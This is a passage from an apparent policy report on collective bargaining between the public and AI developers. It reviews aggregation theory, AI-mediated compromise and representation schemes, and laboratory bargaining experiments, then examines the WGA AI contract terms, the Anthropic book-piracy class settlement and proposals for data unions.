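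List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the paradox also disappears when a group's members can line up so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three employees cannot line up this way. Each is the only one to reject one of the reasons, so whoever stands in the middle has people on both sides who accept the reason he or she rejects.

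Inconsistency can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A public might similarly vote for faster releases, then for stricter tests, then against paying for more inspectors. A developer could hold the public to its first decision and cite the third as a reason to ignore the second.

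### Compromises written by AI

Some researchers hope to use AI to find proposals that large groups will accept. Google DeepMind tried this on real groups with the Habermas Machine, which the next section covers. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a process for writing a shared text, such as a community's constitution.

Each person starts alone with an ideal text. A mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts. In the basic version, people accept the compromise if it is closer to their ideal than the existing text, and those who accept form a new coalition. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority. To measure closeness, Briman and colleagues convert each text into a list of 512 numbers that represent its meaning. A language model writes ten possible compromises, and the mediator chooses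 the one closest to the average of the two coalitions' positions, weighted by coalition size.

In simulations on how to deal with global warming, the best mediator needed 4.8 rounds on average to reach a majority. One that prompted the language model for a single compromise needed 7.5, and one that proposed random sentences needed about 42. These results show that the method can search efficiently, but no people took part. The language model wrote the ideal texts, none longer than 15 words, and formulas determined which proposals each simulated participant accepted. The mediator also had access to every participant's ideal text, and Briman and colleagues leave to future work the possibility that people misreport theirs.

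The process avoids endless cycles because people compare each proposal with the same existing text and the process stops at the first majority. But many texts might win a majority against the existing one, and the mediator decides which of them people see. On the safety scale with a default of 100, both 60 and 20 could pass, so a mediator that favoured the developer could steer the group to 20 without misrepresenting anyone's wishes. In Briman and colleagues' three-person example, the process stops when two people accept the first proposal, and the mediator never consults the third person.

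### Digital representatives

People could instead let an AI system speak for them. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, ask how much people would tell such a system about themselves. In their model, two people each have an AI representative that starts from a prior, its guess about what people in general want. As a person reveals more, her representative's position moves from the prior toward her true preference. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Revealing more takes effort or gives up privacy, and the model treats the burden of revealing everything as infinite.

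Chen and colleagues prove that nobody reveals everything in equilibrium. People whose preferences lie on opposite sides of the prior reveal more than people who are equally far from it on the same side. Opponents compete to pull the decision their way, while people on the same side rely on each other to reveal information.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the prior is 5. If a person reveals a fraction α of her preferences, her representative argues for α times her ideal position plus (1 − α) times 5. She wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and her ideal, plus a communication cost of −ln(1 − α). Chen and colleagues use these functions in their simulations. If one person wants 8 and the other wants 2, each reveals eight-ninths and the decision is 5, the average of their ideals. If both agree on 8, each reveals only two-thirds and the decision is 7.

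This matters more for a larger group. With n people who all want 8, revealing slightly more brings each of them a benefit of 18(1 − α)/n per unit, at a cost of 1/(1 − α). Setting the two equal gives

(1 − α)² = n/18.

| People who all want 8 | Fraction that each reveals | Group decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 7 |
| 8 | 33% | 6 |
| 18 or more | 0% | 5 |

In a group of 18, everyone wants 8 but the group gets 5. This is Olson's free-rider problem, except that people contribute information instead of money. Making communication easier helps, but reducing the effort to a thousandth only raises the limit from 18 people to 18,000. In a group of billions, the outcome would be determined by the prior, which comes from whoever trained the model. A small random panel would do better, because each member would have enough influence to make revealing her views worthwhile.

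Digital representatives can still be worth using when taking part in person is burdensome. In the example with two people who both want 8, they do better with representatives if attending in person would lower each person's payoff by more than about 2.1. The extension to large groups also assumes that people must make an effort to be understood. A system that already had access to their messages could learn their views without that effort, though many people would not want to give a developer's model that access.

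### Simulated bargaining

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system estimate what the affected people would agree to. Contractualism is the view that the right action is one that people would accept in a fair agreement. Actual negotiations are slow and expensive, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use them only when necessary, and otherwise to simulate a negotiation or apply a rule that already reflects an agreement.

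They formalise the ideal agreement with the Nash bargaining solution. The system chooses a method that maximises the expected value of

Δu₁ · Δu₂ · … · Δuₙ − C,

where Δuᵢ is person i's gain compared with no cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method. A full simulation is worthwhile when it improves the agreement by more than it costs.

To test the idea, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that AI agents might face, such as whether to open a protected file that belongs to a colleague nobody can reach. In the easy half, following the usual rule is best, and in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and much worse on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the longest answers. Models asked to choose a method first tended to fall in between on both accuracy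 and length.

Levine and colleagues themselves decided which answers were correct, so high accuracy means the models reproduced the researchers' view of what people would accept. It is not evidence about what a large population would accept, particularly in a dispute where some people must lose.

The formula also leaves important choices to the simulation's operator, who must decide whether to count the public as many parties or as one. With 99 people, the developer's share is 1 per cent if they count as separate parties and 50 per cent if they count as one, as in the joint-bargaining paradox. The operator must also decide what would happen without a deal, which can matter as much as the default in a referendum.

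### Whether simulated consent gives anyone power

In the bargaining models, people have power because the developer needs something from them or because they can do well without a deal. A simulated person has no data to withhold and cannot sue, strike or vote. If a simulation shows that the public would reject an offer, the developer loses nothing by going ahead unless a law or contract forces it to stop.

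Simulation could even weaken the public. Suppose a law requires the consent of a million people but accepts simulated consent. The developer then needs only a simulator that predicts they would agree. If the developer also runs the simulator, it can reword the proposal and try again after every refusal. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing a mistaken yes, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is about 88 per cent.

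A developer could also use an accurate simulator to find out how little each person would accept. In the earlier data-centre example, half of the 100 homeowners would accept $2,000 and the other half needed $10,000. The deal failed because the first group could pretend to need $10,000 too. A developer that could predict each owner's minimum would pay about $600,000 for consent worth $800,000 to it. The project would go ahead, which is efficient, but the developer would keep almost all of the $200,000 gain because the owners would have lost their privacy, which was their main source of bargaining power.

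Simulation is easier to justify as a source of advice. It could show a delegate which terms people might ratify, or reveal a compromise that neither side had noticed. It could also include people who are absent from most negotiations, such as residents of small countries, although nobody can check a simulation of people not yet born. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems representing different stakeholders could debate, with a human committee accepting or rejecting the result. They also consider actual bargaining particularly important in new situations with many parties.

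The developer should not control the simulator if the advice is to be trustworthy. An independent body could run it, publish the list of parties and the assumed default before the first run, report every run, and compare the predictions with answers from a random sample of real people. These precautions would cost little compared with a global vote.

A binding vote by real people would still be the main protection, but the simulator's operator would set the agenda. On the safety scale with a default of 100, a developer that ran the simulator could propose 20 and truthfully report that a majority would accept it. An independent operator could propose 60 to the same voters, and they would accept that too.

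## Experiments on one party facing a group

Bargaining models usually assume that people free ride when they can, sign any agreement that leaves them better off than refusing, and foresee how others will respond. Researchers have tested several of these assumptions by paying people to play small versions of the bargaining games.

### Bargaining in groups of up to twenty

Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, tested whether groups of three, four, ten and twenty people would reach efficient deals. They had introduced the basic design in 1982 with pairs of students. Each pair sat in a room with a chart of numbers, and each number paid the two students different amounts. A coin flip made one of them the "controller", who could pick a number without the other's consent.

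| Number | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

If A is the controller and does not bargain, she takes number 6 and earns $11. Number 1 pays the pair $3 more in total, so B could offer her $8 of his $10 to choose it, which would leave her with $12 and him with $2. The experimenters paid out whatever division the pair wrote on an agreement form. According to McAdams's (1998) survey of this research, 23 of 24 pairs chose the number with the highest total.

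The larger groups in the 1986 experiment did just as well. They chose the most profitable option in 93 per cent of 445 decisions, and the groups of ten and twenty did so in 98 per cent. Showing people only their own payoffs lowered the success rate slightly, from 94 to 91 per cent.

A similar 1985 experiment by Harrison and McKee suggests that the deals themselves produced these results. Pairs missed the best outcome in all 12 decisions when they could not pay each other, but 15 of 17 reached it when they could.

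These results seem to count against the theory that large groups cannot bargain. In the earlier example based on Mailath and Postlewaite's work, ten people with private valuations had at most a 49 per cent chance of buying worthwhile safety tests under any voluntary scheme. The payoffs differ too much for a direct comparison, but people in the laboratory seem to be more open about their valuations than the theory assumes.

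However, the experiments skip the stage at which Dixit and Olson expect large groups to fail, when people decide whether to take part, because Hoffman and Spitzer had already brought everyone together and invited them to bargain. McAdams points out that someone who lives next to a noisy dog kennel may never think of offering its owner money, and that gathering a large group in one place may be the main obstacle.

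The participants could also talk face to face, which makes efficient agreements more likely, and each of the twenty could see who was holding up a deal. The experimenters enforced every deal at no cost. A world public facing a developer has none of these advantages, and a group of twenty is too small to show how quickly success would decline without them.

Even pairs do much worse when the problem gets more complicated. In 1988 Stewart Schwab had students negotiate a labour contract that covered wages, holidays, noise and the company's right to move work elsewhere. Their results counted towards their grades. Only 20 per cent of the 108 contracts captured all the available gains, although all of them had an efficient noise clause. A deal with an AI developer would probably resemble this contract more than a chart with seven numbers.

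People's roles can also distort how they see the facts. Babcock and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of students to negotiate a settlement using the file of a real accident case. Of the pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file, 94 per cent settled, compared with 72 per cent of those who knew their roles beforehand, because each side then read the same evidence in its own favour. The public and a developer would both know their roles before they looked at any evidence about risk.

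Surprisingly, more than half of 114 bargains in Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 experiment ended within a dollar of an equal split. A controller who can earn $11 alone should never accept less, and the Nash bargaining solution would give her $12.50 of the $14. An equal split gives her $7, which is $4 less than she could earn without bargaining.

This generosity depended on how people saw their position and how much was at stake. In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer required some students to win a game to become the controller and told them they had earned the right. Only 32 per cent of splits were then nearly equal, compared with 61 per cent when the experimenters said nothing about earning it. Harrison and McKee found that raising the surplus from $1 to $2 reduced generous divisions from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9. A company that believes it has earned its position, and has billions at stake, is unlikely to share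 with the public out of a sense of fairness.

### How often people sign harmful contracts

Several experiments have tested the exclusive contracts that Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley described, in which a seller pays some buyers to shut out a cheaper rival. For *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) recruited 198 students in Copenhagen, who earned an average of €19 in about 90 minutes. Each student played 20 rounds as a seller or one of two buyers, with partners changing between rounds. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention a rival.

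If both buyers refused the seller's offers, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If at least one accepted, the rival stayed out, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment she had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus its payments. The consent threshold was therefore one buyer out of two. A single acceptance reduced each buyer's earnings by 335 points, or 6.70 Danish kroner, before any payment, and reduced the three players' total from 1,050 points to 830.

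| How the seller made its offers | Rival kept out | Seller's average payments when rival kept out | Seller's average profit | Two buyers' average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers at once | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Different offers to both at once | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

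When the seller has to make equal offers, theory allows any result, because the buyers may or may not coordinate on refusing. In the other three versions, theory predicts that the seller always succeeds. The seller can offer one buyer 336 points, more than she could gain from competition, and still make a profit.

But simply allowing different offers made no significant difference. Only 27 per cent of the pairs of offers used this divide-and-conquer strategy, and they earned the seller an average of 119, compared with 183 for other pairs. One reason is that buyers rejected more than a quarter of offers above 335, even though accepting would have paid them more whatever the other buyer did. Sellers did better with two moderate offers that left each buyer worried about what the other would do.

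Approaching the buyers one at a time was much more effective, although in theory unequal offers made at the same time should work just as well. First buyers almost never accepted offers of 35 points or less, and sellers offered them about 184 on average. Once the first buyer had signed, sellers offered the second only about 5. In theory, the first buyer should also sign for one point or less, because she knows that if she refuses, the seller can buy the second buyer's signature instead.

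Refusing a small offer was not necessarily a mistake. Theory relies on the threat that the seller will sign the second buyer if the first refuses, and sellers carried out that threat unreliably. After a refusal, they often made the second buyer a low offer, which was accepted only 51 per cent of the time when the first offer was public. A first buyer who refused earned 165 points if the second buyer accepted and 500 if not, or about 329 on average. She therefore needed a payment of about 164 to do as well by signing. When the first offer was secret, the second buyer accepted 43 per cent of the time, and the first buyer needed about 191.

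Boone and colleagues suggest another explanation, in which sellers and buyers split the surplus from each contract equally instead of the seller taking all of it. After the first buyer has refused, a contract with the second buyer adds 115 points to what that buyer and the seller earn together. An equal split of this surplus gives the buyer a payment of 392.5 and leaves the seller with 107.5. If the seller and the first buyer expect this, their contract is worth 392.5 to them, and splitting that equally gives the first buyer about 196, close to the actual offers of 182 and 186. The theory predicts offers to second buyers less well, since sellers offered them only about 277 after a refusal.

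Keeping the first offer secret had no significant effect here. But in an earlier version of the experiment, everyone had first played the game with equal offers. Approaching buyers in turn then worked better than simultaneous offers only if the second buyer did not know the first buyer's terms. Boone and colleagues suggest that people who had already done well by refusing together were harder to divide. When the first offer was public, sellers' payments fell significantly over the 20 rounds, so the price of exclusion might have kept falling in a longer experiment.

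Either way, the buyers earned less because the seller succeeded. In the public sequential version, they earned 658 points in total, when they could have had 1,000 by refusing every offer. Confidence in each other would have been enough to get them the other 342 points, without any money or legal power.

### Communication and the number of signatures

If a lack of confidence is the problem, letting buyers talk should help. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested this with one seller and two buyers, who in some sessions could tell each other their intentions without being bound by them. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, communication reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more.

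When the seller could make different offers, it responded to communication by dividing the buyers with unequal offers. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was therefore more common when the seller could discriminate. A promise to refuse together is easy to keep when both buyers face the same modest offer, but not when one of them can get more by signing than by refusing. Buyers are thus best protected when they can communicate and the seller must treat them equally, which is relevant to rules on how developers may approach communities or workers.

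Landeo and Spier's 2008 working paper, also called *Naked Exclusion*, reports that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. In Segal's theory, secrecy can help or hurt the group. Landeo and Spier's experiments and Boone and colleagues' results together give no general reason to expect one or the other.

Buyers were also more likely to sign when a person had designed the offer. In some sessions, a computer repeated the pattern of offers that human sellers had made earlier, and the buyers knew this. In theory, only the amounts should matter. But Landeo (2015) explains in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* that a human seller may make buyers feel they should return a favour, while the rival who loses out is faceless to them.

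In a 2012 follow-up, Landeo and Spier added a fourth player, who represented the rival and earned something only if both buyers refused. This player made no decisions, but in some sessions could send the buyers messages after they had seen the seller's offers. The messages reduced exclusion and led sellers to make better offers. People whom a contract would harm may therefore have some influence if they can speak to those about to sign it, even without a legal right to object.

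Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of buyers and the share of them whose signatures the seller needed. The seller had to make everyone the same offer. Requiring a larger share of signatures and allowing communication each reduced exclusion, but the number of buyers had no significant effect.

The seller's chance of success depends heavily on the threshold, the number of buyers who must sign. Suppose three buyers each sign with probability 40 per cent, independently of each other. The seller succeeds 78 per cent of the time if it needs only one signature, 35 per cent if it needs two, and 6 per cent if it needs all three. Real buyers also respond to the threshold, since a buyer who knows that one signature will not decide the matter has less reason to fear that somebody else will sign.

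Smith's finding about group size is encouraging, but laboratory groups are too small to test what theory predicts for thousands of people. In the earlier example of a project that needed 5,000 consents out of 10,000, a signature cost almost nothing because it was so unlikely to be decisive. With only a handful of buyers, each signature has a fair chance of being decisive. A few minutes of conversation between two students also can't show how well a billion people could coordinate a refusal.

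### Whether groups bargain harder than individuals

Psychologists and economists have also compared groups with individuals in the ultimatum game. One side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the proposal or leave both with nothing. In a well-known 1998 comparison by Bornstein and Yaniv, groups of three discussed each decision before making it.

Groups offered less than individuals did. Anesi and Buisseret cite this experiment and a 2011 experiment by Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour as evidence that groups tend to act more aggressively than individuals. The pattern fits their prediction, but their explanation relies on a tough offer revealing information that matters in later rounds, so it cannot apply to a game with a single round.

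Bornstein and Yaniv also found that groups were willing to accept less. They rarely rejected proposals, even though group proposers offered less than individuals did. Groups therefore came closer to the textbook player, who offers little and accepts anything better than nothing. This attitude is an advantage when making proposals, but it would make a public that receives take-it-or-leave-it offers from a developer easier to exploit.

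Elbittar and colleagues had groups vote on their decisions and varied the voting rule. The rule alone can make a group seem more or less demanding. If each of three members has an 80 per cent chance of accepting an offer, independently of the others, a majority accepts it 90 per cent of the time, but all three accept it only 51 per cent of the time. A proposer who wants a deal therefore has to offer more to a group that requires unanimity, even if its members are individually no more demanding.

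Both experiments used small groups that could reach a decision and stick to it. The results are therefore better evidence of how a negotiating team or a committee of delegates would behave than of how a population that has not chosen such representatives would.

### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

Such a committee might one day include AI agents that represent people, as Krier proposes. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tests how people treat players they believe to be AI. Its data come from 2,234 participants in 776 groups, all recruited online in the United States. In each of ten rounds, three players divided 12 points, and any two could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds.

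Each point was worth up to £0.255, and its value fell to zero over two minutes, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. The researchers paid about £6 an hour, plus a bonus of up to £3.06 based on one randomly chosen round. All three players were human, but each saw the other two labelled as "Human" or "AI" and did not see how they themselves appeared to the others.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18 per cent less than players labelled as human, who earned £0.879.

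| In groups with both labels | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the final agreement | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Average earnings when included | £0.873 | £0.996 |
| Average earnings over all rounds | £0.725 | £0.879 |

Worse terms accounted for about 71 per cent of the gap, and exclusion from agreements accounted for the rest. This breakdown is only descriptive, because inclusion is itself a result of the bargaining. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, Baranski and colleagues found that women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out. A rule that guarantees everyone a place in the agreement would therefore reduce the gender gap more than the gap between labels.

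The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI, who did not know they had this label, made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6. The gap in earnings was nearly twice as large in groups with a human majority (£0.223) as in groups with an AI majority (£0.117). It showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds.

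The researchers also told some participants that the AI players were independent agents, and others that human players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. They expected people to treat delegates better, but the gap was £0.148 for delegates and £0.160 for independent agents. That difference is too small to show that representing a human helped, though it may have helped slightly.

If this carries over to real negotiations, people who send an AI agent to bargain for them may get worse terms than people who go in person, even if the agent bargains just as well. An AI agent might make up for this penalty by saving time or by bargaining better. The penalty also might not hurt the public, because if a developer sent an AI system to negotiate with a committee of people, the developer might be the one to get the worse terms.

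The results call for some caution, partly because nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group do not appear in the analysis. Most of them dropped out or failed a check, and it is unclear whether the label affected who left. About 9 per cent of those who remained said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI. The stakes were also small, and people may learn to treat actual AI agents differently as they get more experience with them.

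The players also often shared when they did not have to. All three joined 57.8 per cent of the agreements for which the researchers had complete records. Models of majority bargaining usually predict that proposers will offer a share only to the players whose votes they need, which here would leave the third player with nothing. Players labelled as AI earned less even in the agreements that all three players joined.

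### What users want separately and together

In the experiments so far, researchers told participants exactly what each outcome was worth. With a real product, researchers have to measure its value to people, and the result depends on whether they ask about one person's choice or everyone's. Leonardo Bursztyn and three co-authors showed this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of more than 1,000 American college students, including both users and non-users of TikTok and Instagram.

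The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The researchers then asked what each student would pay, or want to be paid, if students at the same university deactivated their accounts together. Some answers could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

On average, users wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram by themselves. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Students without an account would have paid even more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

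These answers do not contradict each other. If we assign a value of 0 to the average TikTok user's situation when nobody at her university uses TikTok, her answers imply the following values for the other two situations over the four weeks.

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 |
| The others use it and she doesn't | −$87 |

If the others use TikTok, she is $59 better off using it too. Economists who value a product by how much each user would need to be paid to give it up would conclude that TikTok adds $59 to her well-being. But she would be $28 better off if TikTok did not exist. The usual measure compares using TikTok along with the others to being without it while they use it, and she could only be left out in this way because the product exists.

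For the same reason, millions of people choosing to use a product does not show that they want it to exist. TikTok could charge this user $50 for the four weeks and she would pay it. She would be $78 worse off than if nobody used TikTok, but still better off than if she alone stayed away. Like the two women in the data-market example, she is choosing her best option given what she expects others to do.

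Bursztyn and co-authors estimate that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users are worse off because the platform exists. If the users voted and each followed their own interests, TikTok would lose and Instagram would narrowly survive. If non-users could vote too, Instagram might also lose, so even a collective decision depends on who takes part.

The same trap could arise with AI. Students or job applicants might all prefer that nobody used AI to write essays or applications, yet each would fall behind by giving it up alone. But the study covers only two social media platforms and four weeks of student life, so it doesn't show how common such traps are. People can also predict what they would miss on their own more easily than they can imagine a whole university without TikTok, which makes the answers about collective deactivation less certain.

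### Group statements written by AI

Asking what people would want together gives a number, but a public that negotiates also has to agree on what to say. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses AI to help people do this. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran trials with 5,734 people in Britain and published them in October 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

The system worked with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

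1. Each member wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined these predicted rankings.
3. The members saw the most promising drafts, ranked them, and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to draft a revised statement, and the members voted again.

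The researchers also had human mediators write statements from the same opinions. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased. However, the mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the system can outperform a professional mediator. Agreement among members also rose by about 8 percentage points on average.

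Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, and opinions again converged. They also analysed the texts and found that revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view.

The system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic, as its creators acknowledge. If a group shares a false belief about an AI model's safety, a statement that everyone endorses may repeat it. The members also never talked to each other, so they could not build the trust that helped groups in other experiments.

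People may also be reluctant to use such a system. In 2025 Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about public deliberation with AI assistance were less willing to take part and expected worse discussions than those who read about deliberation run by humans. This resembles the penalty for players labelled as AI. The British participants, by contrast, had agreed to take part and judged the statements themselves.

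For bargaining, the main limitation of the trials is that members didn't have to give anything up to endorse a statement about the voting age, and no opponent tried to divide them. Three regions that endorsed the same statement about AI safety could still split if a developer offered two of them more money at the expense of the third. The trials therefore test whether AI can help a group find wording its members accept, which would be useful before negotiations begin, but not whether the group would stay united afterwards.

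### How the results compare with the predictions

The experiments support the theory's main warnings about separate deals, but people in them cooperate and resist unfair offers more than the models assume.

| Prediction | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who can bargain freely reach an efficient deal | Hoffman and Spitzer | Largely confirmed for up to 20 people who had already gathered |
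| Someone with a legal right gets at least what that right is worth alone | Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 and 1985 experiments | Often wrong, but closer to the truth when people had "earned" the right |
| A seller that can make unequal offers always succeeds | Boone and colleagues | Wrong for simultaneous offers, which succeeded 59% of the time |
| A seller that approaches buyers in turn succeeds at almost no cost | Boone and colleagues | Success rose to 74–81%, but at a substantial cost |
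| Talk that binds nobody makes no difference | Landeo and Spier, Smith | Wrong when offers were equal, since talking reduced exclusion |
| Groups make tougher offers than individuals | Bornstein and Yaniv | Confirmed, but groups also accepted less |
| A majority shares only with the members it needs | Godazgar and colleagues | Wrong in 58% of agreements, which included all three players |
| People may separately choose something they would collectively reject | Bursztyn and co-authors | Confirmed for most TikTok users and nearly half of Instagram users |
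| A mediator can find a compromise that members accept | Tessler and colleagues | Supported for written statements, but untested for costly deals |

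## Negotiations with AI developers on behalf of many people

In the experiments, researchers gathered the group, explained the payoffs and enforced any agreement they reached. In a real dispute over AI, someone first has to get the authority to act for many people and find something to bargain with. Film writers can stop working, and authors can sue over copied books. People worried about AI safety in general have much less to withhold, so they depend mostly on public officials, courts and developers' restraint.

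### The screenwriters' contracts

In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly because they feared studios would replace them with AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), bargains with an alliance of studios. The studios decide whether to use AI in place of writers and whether to license scripts to AI developers, though most are not developers themselves.

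US labour law gives a union with majority support the exclusive right to bargain for everyone in the group it represents, including people who voted against it. For example, individual writers can negotiate better terms than the union minimum, but a studio can't pay one of them to accept less. This rules out many divide-and-conquer offers.

Under the 2023 contract, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios must disclose when text they give writers is AI-generated, and cannot require writers to use AI. The contract left open whether writers' existing work may be used to train AI, but the Guild kept the right to challenge such use (DLA Piper, 2023).

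The 2026 contract keeps these protections and adds limited terms on AI training. According to the WGA's summary, a studio must now notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial system that generates new material. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The summary mentions no veto and no guaranteed share of the money.

The writers' bargaining position helps explain why they got more protection for their jobs than for their old scripts. A studio needs writers for new scripts, but it usually owns the scripts it has already commissioned, so a developer that wants to train on them needs the studio's consent rather than the writer's.

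The Guild also had to balance AI against its other demands, since a union has only one strike threat to support everything it asks for. Its main goal in 2026 was to rescue its health fund, and it won a package that should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years. The Guild didn't strike this time, and Fortune (2026) reported a tentative deal after roughly three weeks of talks. Members ratified the deal by 4,282 votes to 456 (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). They voted on the whole package, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the AI terms.

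The contract runs until May 2030, a long time given how quickly AI changes. It does not cover novelists, journalists or translators, and it does not bind a developer that gets scripts without a studio's help.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Book authors had no union that could bargain with the company. In 2024 a small group of writers filed a class action in the United States, suing Anthropic on behalf of everyone in the same position.

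In 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, meaning that it needed no permission, but that storing pirated copies in a central library broke the law. So the authors could not threaten to withhold their books from training, but Anthropic still needed them to release their claims over the pirated copies. The law usually sets minimum damages of $750 per work and allows up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works in the case, the total could range from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

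A class action can bind people who never took part. A court first decides that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers can fairly represent the class. An administrator then notifies the members, and anyone who does not opt out by the deadline remains in the class. Members do not vote on a settlement; a judge decides whether it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate", and can approve it even if some members would rather go to trial.

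The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that the administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members. For 506,194 of them, at least one notice was not returned as undeliverable. Only 350 people or companies validly opted out on time, removing 1,802 works, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the works. For the other 41,970, the owners stood to lose their claims and get nothing.

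The court enforced the deadline strictly. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer who tried to opt out more than four months late, had to stay in. The court made exceptions for two late applicants, the novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew. Esquivel lives in Mexico, could not understand the English notice, and had suffered a stroke.

This arrangement avoided the participation problem that Dixit and Olson described, because people were included unless they opted out, and those who opted out got no payment. The lawyers' fees came out of the common fund, so nobody could benefit from the settlement without sharing the legal costs. The settlement also ended nearly all the claims against Anthropic at once, which no group of volunteers could have offered.

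Lawyers who can bind half a million people may settle for too little or keep too much, and the judge is the main safeguard against this. In the Anthropic settlement, the lawyers first asked for 20 per cent of the fund and then for 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million, which was almost seven times the value of their hours at normal rates. The judge allowed about $101.6 million. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work. The figure would have been about $2,855 if owners had claimed every work, so those who did not respond increased the payment to those who did.

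Authors and publishers then have to share the money. For most books still under a publishing contract, the default is an equal split, which leaves the author with about $1,560. The publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, expects about $21 million. Many authors resent the publishers' share, but publishers helped the administrator find the authors.

The settlement leaves out books that lack an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and books whose owners did not register the copyright in time. Owners of excluded books get nothing but can still sue. Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies, but authors gained no control over future training. The court refused requests for a licensing scheme and for the deletion of AI models because these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. Class members can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company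 did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Some authors thought they could do better outside the settlement. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, opted out and sued Anthropic and five other companies with several other writers. Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'* quotes their complaint that class settlements let AI companies buy off valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates", since $3,000 is only 2 per cent of the $150,000 maximum. But an author can't count on winning the maximum. If a separate suit cost her $50,000, she would need about a 35 per cent chance of winning the full $150,000 to do as well as in the settlement. Authors who share the costs of a suit could do as well with a much lower chance of winning.

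The judge gave final approval to the settlement in *Bartz v Anthropic* on 20 July 2026, but nobody had been paid by then. According to Pawlak (2026), the class lawyers expected payments to start at the end of the year at the earliest, with about 70 per cent paid in the first stage and the rest later. Writer Beware lists three appeals filed in August. Two are from law firms that want a share of the fees. The third, from a class member who objects to the settlement's terms, could delay payments considerably.

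### Bargaining over data before anyone copies it

The settlement paid authors after the fact. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information negotiate in advance. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would pool their data and authorise trusted intermediaries to bargain for them. The intermediaries could ask for payment, reports on how a developer uses the data, and limits on what it does with the resulting models.

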